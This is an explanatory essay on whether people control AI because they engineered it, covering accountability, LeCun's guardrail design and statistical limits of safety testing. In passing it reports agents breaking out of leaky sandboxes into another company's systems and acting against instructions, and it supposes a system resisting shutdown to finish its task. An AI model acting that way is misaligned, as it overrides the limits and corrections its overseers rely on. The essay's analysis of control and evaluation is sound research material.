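# Can AI systems be assumed controllable because people engineered them?

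## What it means to say that people control AI and answer for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for computer systems that do things people would call intelligent if a person did them, such as answering questions, driving a car or writing software. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable systems. Because people make these systems, many conclude that people can control them, and that the makers or owners can answer for whatever the systems do. Regulators who accept this conclusion only have to find a system's owner and make the owner pay for any harm, but those who doubt it will first want evidence that somebody can stop the system when it goes wrong.

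Set out in steps, the reasoning is this:

1. People built the system.
2. People can control what they build.
3. Whoever controls a thing is fully accountable for it.

If all three steps hold for AI, people control AI and are fully accountable for it. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject at least one of the steps. Each step fails in some everyday cases.

Nobody designed a dog's nervous system. Breeders chose which animals would mate, and trainers rewarded some habits and discouraged others. The dog's owner can usually call it back, keep it on a lead and answer for it. Step 1 is therefore false of the dog, but people still have a fair amount of control over it and accountability for it.

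Engineers build a dam from drawings that cover every part of it. But in a flood larger than the spillway (the channel that releases excess water) can carry, water comes over the top even after the operators open every gate. During those hours step 2 is false, however complete the drawings were.

For a medicine, the problem with step 3 is the word "fully". A doctor decides who takes a drug, how much, and when to stop. But if the factory shipped a contaminated batch, hardly anyone would hold the doctor fully accountable for the patients it poisoned. Most of the blame would belong to the manufacturer, and some of it perhaps to an inspector.

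### Trained models and agents

Whether AI is more like the dog or the dam depends partly on how people make it. In a conventional program, people write the rules. A programmer who wants a bank's software to refuse withdrawals above a limit writes a line that compares each withdrawal with that limit, and anyone who reads code can find that line later.

A trained model is an AI system whose behaviour comes from adjusting numerical weights on data, not from rules that people wrote. The developers start with a very large network of simple arithmetic operations. The weights, often billions of them, determine how the network turns an input into an output. At first they are random and the output is nonsense. To make a language model, a training program feeds the network a stretch of text, measures the error in its prediction of the next word or word fragment, and shifts each weight slightly in the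 direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with more text an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training use other scores, such as people's ratings of the model's answers or whether code it wrote passes a test.

People wrote the training program and chose the data and the scores. They did not choose the weights one by one, and the file of weights contains long lists of numbers with no readable rule. Step 1 is therefore true of the training process but only indirectly true of the resulting behaviour. People disagree about how much control this indirect authorship leaves to the designer.

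When a system learns its rule from data, people can check less in advance. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, describes the usual order of work in engineering: decide on a rule, write it down as requirements, build the system, then verify that it meets the requirements and that the requirements capture the goal. This works well for bridges but badly for tasks where nobody can state the rule, such as recognising objects in photographs. For those tasks, developers leave the details to a system that extracts patterns from data. Kroll argues that the resulting rule escapes even the basic scrutiny that engineers and policymakers give to a rule they wrote themselves. Developers can still test the finished model, but tests only sample its behaviour and don't reveal the rule behind it.

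An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without approval of each step. A chatbot answers a question and leaves any action to the person who asked. An agent told to repair a website may read the files, change the code, run it, search the internet for help with an error, install another program and try again, taking a hundred such steps before anyone looks. The same model can be used for both, with differences in the tools and permissions people give it and how often they check its work. People can check a chatbot's answer before relying on it, but an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone sees it.

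### The main terms

Several words that mean nearly the same thing in ordinary talk have different meanings in this debate. The table applies each word to the same imaginary case, an agent that pays a company's bills.

| Term | Meaning | The bill-paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The probability that a system does what people specified, under stated conditions, for a stated time | It pays 998 of 1,000 ordinary invoices correctly in a month |
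| Safety | Freedom from harm that people judge unacceptable | No error can empty the account that wages come from |
| Controllability | The degree to which authorised people can direct, stop and correct a system, including when it behaves unexpectedly | A manager can halt a payment run halfway and recall the money |
| Alignment | The degree to which a system's own tendencies match what its developers or users intend | It queries a suspicious invoice although no instruction covers the case |
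| Accountability | An obligation to explain conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences | The finance director has to explain a wrong payment to the board |
| Moral responsibility | Deserving praise or blame for an outcome | A clerk who noticed a fraud and kept quiet deserves blame |
| Liability | A legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty | The company owes a supplier damages |

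A system can easily be reliable but hard to control, or the reverse. An AI agent might pay every bill on time for two years and still be very hard to stop, if it has set up standing orders at several banks and the one employee who knew the passwords has left. A robot vacuum cleaner that jams under the sofa most days is unreliable, but one press of a button stops it. A record of reliability is therefore weak evidence of controllability, particularly because people tend to need to stop a system in conditions that its specification left out.

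A reliable system can still be unsafe if its specification is wrong. Kroll distinguishes two meanings of "correctness". Engineers usually call a system correct if it follows the rules laid down for it, but the word can also require that those rules were the right ones. For example, an agent that reliably pays every invoice in the approved format will also pay a forger who has learned the format.

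Alignment is also distinct from control. An employer cannot control an honest employee on an island without a telephone, even though that employee is well aligned. A thief under constant watch is fairly controllable despite being badly aligned. Alignment can make up for missing control only for someone who has good reason to believe the system is aligned, and having a list of its weights is not such a reason.

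### Control of a machine and control over outcomes

Controllability, or control in the narrow sense, means that people can direct, stop or correct a particular machine. Most writing on AI uses "control" in this sense, so "loss of control" means that people can no longer adequately do these things with an AI system.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes researchers for writing at length about losing control of AI without first defining control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants. The clause about foregone conclusions excludes trivial cases, such as wanting the sun to rise. The definition doesn't require power over any particular object, which the paper illustrates with a farmer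 who brings in a great harvest but cannot cook and goes hungry.

On their account, anyone in control needs four things. First, they must be able to set goals and change them later. Second, they need a working control loop, in which someone or something senses the surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes, and then starts again. Third, they need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, known as "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and organisms). Fourth, the parts of the system must pursue compatible goals. The flooded dam lacked the third. The gauges worked, the operators made the right decision and everyone wanted the same thing, but the gates could not pass enough water.

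People can control an AI system in the narrow sense but not in the broad sense, or the reverse. Imagine a hospital that schedules operations with an AI system and has let go the staff who used to do it by hand. Managers can switch the system off at any moment, so they control it in the narrow sense. But if they did, they could not get patients into theatre, so they have little control over the outcome they care about. Conversely, Chin and colleagues hold that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. They also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption is enough, and that systems far short of superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses human abilities) can cause such a loss.

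By this broad definition, a long postal strike also takes control away from people, and the paper acknowledges that the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. The definition therefore does little to identify what is new about AI. Step 2 of the inference concerns what builders can do with their own product, so the narrow sense is the right one there. The broad sense explains why the answer matters and shows that a working off switch may be of little use.

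According to the paper, control in both senses depends on the level at which it is exercised and on who holds it. The claim that people control AI is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people and what they can do. For example, a developer may be able to withdraw a model from the market while a customer cannot stop a task halfway through, and the person whose loan application the model is processing can do neither.

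### Accountability, blame and compensation

Accountability must be specified in the same way. Kroll treats it as a relationship in which one party answers to another for certain outcomes in certain contexts, and as dependent on records of how people built the system and how it ran. Without those records, whoever judges an outcome cannot connect it to anyone's conduct.

The outcomes in question also depend on the level at which one examines the system. In Kroll's example of a system that predicts credit risk, one can ask whether the score accurately rates the risk of default, whether it would stand up in litigation, or whether the distribution of risk across society that it reflects is morally acceptable. The same score might pass the first test and fail the last, and the programmers are hardly the right people to answer for all three.

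Causing a harm is also different from deserving blame for it, as the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 showed. On 4 June 1996, thirty-seven seconds after launch, both the backup and active copies of a subroutine crashed while converting a number to a format too small to hold it. The backup failed first, and the active copy, running the same computation, failed almost at once. The guidance software treated the resulting bad data as a real deviation and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off, began to break up and destroyed itself, at a direct loss of about $370 million. The subroutine had no purpose after liftoff, but engineers had left it running in case the launch was briefly delayed.

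The cause was clear to within a few lines of code, yet Kroll recounts that no individual or single part of the development team was held directly responsible. Programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and managers could each have exposed the fault, but they had looked only at their own parts of the project. Kroll does not regard this as a failure of accountability, because the European Space Agency was responsible for the accident and blamed the whole development organisation, and engineering practice changed significantly. An organisation can answer for something when no one person plausibly could. Kroll also notes the opposite danger, that after accidents with autonomous systems people often blame "human error" by an operator who had little meaningful control over the machine.

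Ariane's software consisted of written rules, which investigators could read afterwards. The worry with trained models is that investigators can't trace a failure as far back, which leaves a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame.

A person can be liable without being to blame. In many places, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even after taking every reasonable precaution. Lawyers call this strict liability because it does not depend on proof of carelessness. So the link between control and accountability in step 3 does not always hold in either direction. The doctor had control but was not fully accountable, and the owner whose dog slipped its lead has to pay for something no one controlled at that moment.

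### "Should control" and "do control"

In late 2026, company leaders and heads of government repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. Nearly all of these statements are about what people should do, and agreeing that people should control AI doesn't establish whether they do.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the United Nations Security Council in September that increasingly autonomous systems could "make decisions that ...", and argued that powerful AI should remain under human control (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). His argument is a demand, and it has a point only because his forecast about the facts might come true. In November Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea".

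The dispute sharpened on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe to do so. Mills contrasted this with a post by Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, which said "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Anthropic replied that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. According to Castro, Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it carry out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. This distinction is useful because a passenger who lets a machine drive can still choose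 the destination and stop the car. An AI system can therefore carry out a whole task and remain controllable, though this is not guaranteed.

Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk of human control without substantially changing what they build. He warned that if AI builds successive generations of AI with too little supervision, capabilities could advance faster than people can control them. This warning bears on step 1 as well as step 2, because "people built it" would then be only partly true.

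The software developer O'Shei (2026) objected more bluntly in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, a response to an earlier post in which Altman had said that humans must never cede control to superintelligence. O'Shei called the argument incoherent because it assumes that people can build superintelligence and keep control of it. The short blog post does not show that this assumption is false, but it identifies it correctly, because telling people never to give up control presupposes that they have it and will be able to keep it.

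Governments used similar language after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This covers all AI, but the report presents it as Xi's position, not as a joint commitment. The American account is narrower. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

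Involvement is also a weaker condition than control. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but may have no real chance to correct it. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained which decisions need a person, what that person must be able to see and refuse, or how either country would know that the other was keeping to the agreement.

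## The view that people can control what they design

The best-known defender of step 2, that people can control what they build, is Yann LeCun. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, the technology behind trained models. Hinton and Bengio now worry that people could lose control of AI, and LeCun thinks they are wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun called this and similar incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes (closed environments that keep a program away from other systems). He said the agents did exactly what people had asked of them. But a week earlier, in *Professor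 Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio had said that agents had acted against instructions.

LeCun uses "preventable" to mean that engineers who do the work properly can get control of AI systems and keep it. He does not claim that AI companies have their systems under control at every moment, and he says many of them don't understand cybersecurity.

### LeCun's argument

In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years as chief AI scientist at Meta, LeCun rejected the idea that a more intelligent being will want to take over. He sees no correlation between intelligence and the desire to dominate, even among humans, and thinks the desire evolved in social species with hierarchies. He gives the example of orangutans, which are clever and mostly solitary and, he says, have no wish to dominate anybody. On this view, a machine doesn't have that evolutionary history, so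 it will have only the drives its makers give it.

The orangutan is an awkward example because adult males fight each other over females, but the general point doesn't depend on it. Being good at solving problems doesn't require a primate's ambitions. It is less clear that a system will have only the drives its makers intended. Language models learn from human writing, which expresses a great deal of ambition. A system might also resist being shut down simply because it could not finish its task afterwards. This argument matters most to people who think advanced AI cannot be controlled.

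LeCun told TIME that engineers can hard-wire objectives so that a system "by construction" cannot produce an output that breaches its guardrails. He thought writing these guardrails would be easier than critics suppose, because it resembles writing laws for people. At a conference in March 2025, he said of superintelligent systems, "We're going to be their boss," as Shibu (2025) reported in *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’*. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he compares scientists' future relationship with AI to a supervisor's relationship with a doctoral student, except that the student is eventually supposed to become independent.

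The comparison with law is less reassuring than he suggests. People break laws, and companies pay specialists to find actions that are legal but defeat the law's purpose. A system that searches for the easiest action its rules permit does something similar, without any ill will. Legislators close loopholes by amending the law after somebody has used them, so this step of the argument depends on the next one, repeated refinement.

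LeCun compares making AI safe to refining the jet engine. He told TIME that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on it without testing it first. Almost anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but making a reliable one took expertise and decades of work. He believes that people who call AI unsafe are describing ways it could fail, and that the work of making it reliable has hardly begun because nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system. He also expects there to be time for that work. At the AI for Good conference in July 2025, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he predicted that engineers would first build a system at the level of a rat or a cat and make it safe before they reached human level.

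The incidents of 2026 did not change Yann LeCun's mind. According to a Korean report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said in Seoul on 12 October that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He also said that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear. At the VivaTech fair in Paris the same year, he said that email had brought spam and scams and that "we fixed those too", in the paraphrase of French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Filters do catch most spam now, but email fraud still costs businesses billions of dollars a year, so people have learned to live with the harm more than they have controlled it.

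### Objective-driven design

LeCun calls the kind of system he has in mind "objective-driven". His confidence depends on how such a system would work, which many summaries of his view leave out.

LeCun (2023), a set of slides for a talk at MIT, describes a system with several modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A world model predicts how that state would change if the system took a given action. A cost module scores the predicted states, and an actor looks for the actions that lead to the best score.

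Let s₀ be the current state and a₁, a₂, …, aₙ a possible sequence of actions. The world model W predicts each state from the previous state and action: s₁ = W(s₀, a₁), s₂ = W(s₁, a₂), and so on. A task objective T measures how far the final state is from the goal. A guardrail objective G adds a penalty for danger along the way. In the simplest version, the system searches for the sequence with the lowest total, T(sₙ) + G(s₁, …, sₙ), before it acts.

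Suppose a warehouse robot has to bring a crate to a loading bay. T is the distance between the crate and the bay, and G becomes very large whenever the robot comes within a metre of a person. The robot's planner first tries the straight route in the world model, which predicts that the robot would pass half a metre from a packer. This makes the total of T and G very large, so the planner tries other routes until it finds one that goes round her.

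The guardrail is meant to be permanent. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, which covers an earlier version of the design, describes a cost module with two parts. The "intrinsic cost" is hard-wired, and training cannot alter it. The critic learns from experience to predict the future intrinsic cost. Engineers could still rewrite the intrinsic cost between versions, as refining it would require, but the system could not.

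Language models, by contrast, produce an answer one word fragment at a time, and a pure language model has no step that compares the expected result of an action with a fixed goal. The prompt supplies the objective, which LeCun told the Geneva audience is a very weak specification because everything depends on how the model was trained to respond. Developers make the model safer mainly by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good and bad answers. LeCun distrusts this method because, as he explains in *Learning Abstractions*, developers can fine-tune for common questions, but the number of possible questions is infinite, and a system that looked brilliant may produce nonsense outside its training examples. He wants systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", as he said in a February 2025 Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

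LeCun repeated the criticism in Seoul, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese report of the event. He said that language models are open to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules) and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain them fully. An objective-driven system, he said, would check its safety constraints before each action. He admitted that this is technically hard but called it an engineering problem. LeCun is therefore closer to his critics on the language models that companies sell today than his reputation suggests. His optimism about control rests largely on machines that don't exist yet. For present ones, he relies on better sandboxes and on his belief that the models are not clever enough to be a serious threat.

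The design would let engineers read the guardrail, argue about it and test it, which they can't do with a preference spread over billions of weights. They could also intervene after the system has made a plan and before it acts. Some current systems already work a little like this. LeCun acknowledges that developers now make language models generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, though he considers this a primitive form of search.

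Even if everything works, however, "safe by construction" guarantees only that the system takes no action whose *predicted* outcome breaches the guardrail *as written*. The warehouse robot can still hit a man who steps out from behind a shelf if the world model did not predict him. The rule about keeping a metre away from people also depends on identifying which parts of the camera image are people, and in LeCun's design trained networks do this. His company, AMI Labs, says its world models learn abstract representations that ignore unpredictable details. This makes sense for prediction, but a child's hand at the edge of a conveyor belt may be such a detail, and the guardrail cannot protect the hand if the representation leaves it out.

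If the guardrail in the simple formula is a penalty added to the task score, a valuable enough task can outweigh it. LeCun's later wording, that the system can only accomplish its objective "subject to the guardrails", suggests a strict limit instead. A strict limit would keep the task from outweighing the guardrail, but it may leave a robot in a crowded warehouse with no permitted route, so the robot needs a safe fallback. The robot can stop, but an aircraft in flight would need a different fallback.

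Research from 2026 supports these doubts, though none of it tests LeCun's full design. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate prediction alone does not show that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports experiments that added a world model's predictions to the guardrails of language-model agents. Using the predictions more did not steadily improve safety. Constraining agents by the predictions gave useful protection in some cases, but the benefit varied between models and environments, the agents sometimes finished fewer tasks, and running costs rose substantially.

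The planning half of the idea has better evidence. Language Log reproduces the summary of a 2025 paper on V-JEPA 2, a world model from LeCun's group at Meta. The researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, and it planned how robot arms would pick up and place objects in two laboratories where they had collected no data. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show whether a guardrail would hold against a much more capable planner. In Geneva, LeCun said that how to "design or train" objectives and guardrails so that a system does nothing dangerous is "not a solved problem". If engineers train the guardrails instead of writing them, they will lose much of the advantage that writing them would have given.

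### How jets became safe

Passenger jets did start out dangerous. The first, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In early 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months of each other and killed all 56 people aboard. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety*, traced the worldwide record from 1968, when jets were already common:

| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
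|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of flying fell by a factor of nearly 40 in about half a century, and it kept falling long after most people considered flying safe. LeCun is right about this. But TIME's editors added a note to his interview saying that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error, and the improvement did not come from design alone.

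Much of engineers' control over aircraft came from investigating accidents. After the second Comet airliner crash, British government researchers submerged a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the fuselage split from a crack at the corner of an opening. The cause was metal fatigue, and afterwards every manufacturer knew to look for it. Investigators of an AI incident can read the record of what an agent did, if the developer kept one, but they usually can't find the fault in the model that caused it. Developers can train the bad behaviour away, but doing so shifts many weights at once and may change the model's behaviour elsewhere. Developers also still carry out many of these investigations themselves, whereas air accident investigators in most countries are independent of the manufacturer.

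Redundancy helped too. Regulators require a twin-engined airliner to be able to complete its take-off on one engine if the other fails late in the run. This works because two engines seldom fail at the same moment for the same reason. Developers can easily run a second copy of a model to check the first, but both copies have the same weights and will tend to make the same mistakes, as the two copies of Ariane's subroutine did. A different kind of check, such as a rule that blocks payments above a limit, is more like the second engine.

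The comparison is most contested on certification. In Geneva, the journalist Nicholas Thompson told LeCun that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world and AI is barely regulated. LeCun denied there was much difference. He said that AI systems that read medical scans or help to drive cars also need testing and official approval, and that chatbots don't because the risk of major harm from them is small. He had a fair point about scanners and cars. His remark about chatbots reflected conditions in July 2025, and a year later agents built on language models were breaking into other companies' systems.

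Aviation also shows what happens when certification weakens. Boeing's engineers designed the 737 MAX's flight-control system, yet its software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The American regulator had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the fleet, for about 20 months in the United States.

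Airlines and pilots learn from one another's near misses as well as from crashes. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers and published its findings. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents to regulators, but AI has no reporting system as open or as long established. LeCun proposes publishing the models themselves. In Geneva he argued that open-source software is safer because more people examine it, and that outsiders can hardly assess a system they can't run and modify.

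The argument is sound as far as inspection goes, but it conflicts with his aviation analogy. Jets became safer partly because authorities could ground them, as they did with the Comet and the MAX. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can have a copy, and nobody can recall every copy. If researchers then find a fault in the model, the faulty version stays in use as long as somebody wants to run it.

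### The objection that developers grow models and don't design them

Critics of LeCun's view say that AI developers, unlike aircraft engineers, don't know what each part of their system is for. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers grow an AI instead of crafting it. Developers write the training program but don't know how the finished model produces a conversation or a plan, so they can't look inside to check which goals, if any, it has acquired.

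Some developers, as well as critics, describe AI models this way. Dario Amodei, whose company sells such models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that they are "grown more than they are built", a saying he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. He compared training to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria, because people set the conditions but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, still says that the companies behind the leading models do not fully understand how those models work.

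LeCun could accept all this about language models and answer that it is one more reason to replace them. But his own design would only reduce the problem, because its perception module, world model and critic are also trained networks. People would write one part of the system, the intrinsic cost, but its information about what is happening would come from trained parts.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object to relying on trial and error. The Comet crashes killed 56 people, but the engineers, investigators and airlines survived to learn from them. If the first attempt at an AI system capable of overpowering humanity went wrong, no one could make a second. They think tests on weaker systems help only so far, because a system that could succeed in acting against people will differ in at least that respect from all the earlier ones.

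LeCun replies that there will be no such leap. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, each failure should be only slightly worse, and people will learn in time. The incidents so far fit his picture fairly well, since everyone involved survived them and companies had the chance to repair their sandboxes. They don't settle the matter, because the disagreement is about systems that nobody has built. Gradual progress also helps only if people stop to fix each fault before they build the next system. Aviation engineers had time to do this over the decades that LeCun praises, but AI companies in a commercial race may not.

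A different reply to the "grown" objection is that engineers have never needed to fully understand what they make. Smiths made good steel long before anyone knew what carbon did to iron. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain only in the 1970s. Anaesthetists still cannot fully explain why their drugs make people unconscious, yet patients are right to trust them. *AI and World Models* (2026) makes the related argument that people who can't explain the trained network inside a device can still build and test a theory of how the whole device responds to its inputs. On this view, a self-driving taxi is safe if we can expect it to drive more safely than humans and nobody can sabotage it into driving dangerously.

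This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people can't control what they don't understand. It works best for things with a narrow use. The makers of a self-driving taxi can count its crashes, but an agent with internet access may do almost anything a person can do at a keyboard. Ignorance has also caused harm in medicine. Thalidomide, which doctors prescribed for morning sickness in the late 1950s, harmed more than 10,000 children before its makers withdrew it, and governments responded by requiring much stronger evidence before a drug goes on sale. People trust aspirin because of its record and the trials, and designing the molecule atom by atom would have made no difference. So on this view control is possible, but people can't infer it from the fact that they designed something.

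The remaining reply is that the ignorance may be temporary. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, has made progress. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached its answers. They found that when it wrote a rhyming couplet, candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They had found a mechanism, changed it and got the result they predicted, which is close to what an engineer does with an engine.

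The researchers also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, as children learn at school, but internally one pathway had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. So developers can't find out what a model is doing just by asking it. The tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they cautioned that even then it captured a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

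## The view that control has to be demonstrated, because engineered systems fail

Developers who can't read a model's behaviour from its weights can still run it for a long time, count the failures and release it if there are few enough. That is enough for a toaster, but safety engineers have argued since the early 1990s that it can't work for systems that could kill many people, because nobody can run the test for long enough. They were writing about ordinary software, which people had written line by line, so the argument doesn't depend on anything peculiar to AI.

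Engineers in this older tradition want evidence about each system before anyone relies on it, because they have seen too many carefully designed systems fail. LeCun, by contrast, expects careful engineers to get control of what they design.

### What a clean test record shows

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start, but the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably, so the failures look random from outside. If a system fails at random at an average rate of λ failures per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT).

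Suppose a system has run for T hours without a failure. Its true failure rate, λ, might still be fairly high, but the higher it is, the less likely a clean run would have been. Statisticians usually rule out any rate at which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The limit is therefore the rate at which e^(−λT) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives λT ≈ 2.996, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/T.

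Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If none of 3,000 patients taking a drug has a stroke, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

For the most critical equipment on airliners, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system meeting this target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Showing by testing, with 95% confidence, that a system meets the target would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for a single unit, or 342 years for a thousand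 units running side by side.

Butler and Finelli's own example uses a stricter standard of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculate that a single unit that just met this standard would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result for an observer who knows only that a system has run for T hours without failure. They put the probability that it will run another t hours without failure at T/(T + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore gives only even odds of a second thousand.

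The same calculation works for an AI agent if we count tasks instead of hours. Suppose a company will accept one serious failure in a million tasks. If each task has a chance p of a serious failure, the chance of n tasks in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, so the company needs about 3 million tasks without a serious failure to be 95% confident that the agent meets this limit.

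Three million tasks is a lot of testing, but it takes far less than 342,000 years. If each task takes ten minutes, a thousand copies of the agent can finish them all in three weeks, which makes agents much easier to test than aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap, fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about whether the test equipment works properly and whether failures are correctly identified. Somebody, or more likely another AI system, has to spot a serious failure among 3 million records of an agent's work. If the checker misses half of the serious failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

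The test is also hard to pass. An agent that only just met the target would average three failures in 3 million tasks and have a 5% chance of passing. To have a 50% chance, its failure rate would need to be less than a quarter of the target rate. If it fails once and the developers retrain it, they have a different model and, strictly speaking, should start the count again, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about hand-written code, where a programmer might change one line, and it applies even more to retraining.

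Most published safety tests are too small, by several orders of magnitude, to test for rare, catastrophic harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight sets of test prompts. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. That is enough for common harms, since Kaur calculates that 299 prompts are sufficient to test for a harm that occurs once in a hundred requests. But a model that handles all 520 safely might still fail about once in 170 similar requests.

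Developers' reports may not give enough information for even this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares how several developers present their results and finds that OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. If a developer reports 0% without the number of attempts or a rounding rule, a reader can't tell whether there were any failures.

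With agents, how much a clean test record shows also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure. Evaluators test each step ten times, and the agent fails every time. They want to be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task is no more than 1 in 100. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports this for up to 185 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports it for only 10. An agent that saves its work between attempts is closer to the second case.

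### Debugging and spare versions

Engineers repair the faults they find in a program, so they might hope to predict its future reliability from its past improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as its programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard once 23 bugs had been removed, but testers would wait about 340,000 years to see the last of these cause a failure. The worst faults tend to appear first, and later ones take longer to find and improve the program less when repaired. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

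Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two will fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. Ordinary testing could then show that the system meets the aviation target.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program, all written to the same specification, on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so an input that one team's version gets wrong is likely to be one that another team's version gets wrong too. A program that takes a vote among the versions may still be better than any single version, but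 engineers can't calculate its failure rate by multiplying the versions' failure rates. The same problem affects any calculation that multiplies the failure rates of layered AI safeguards.

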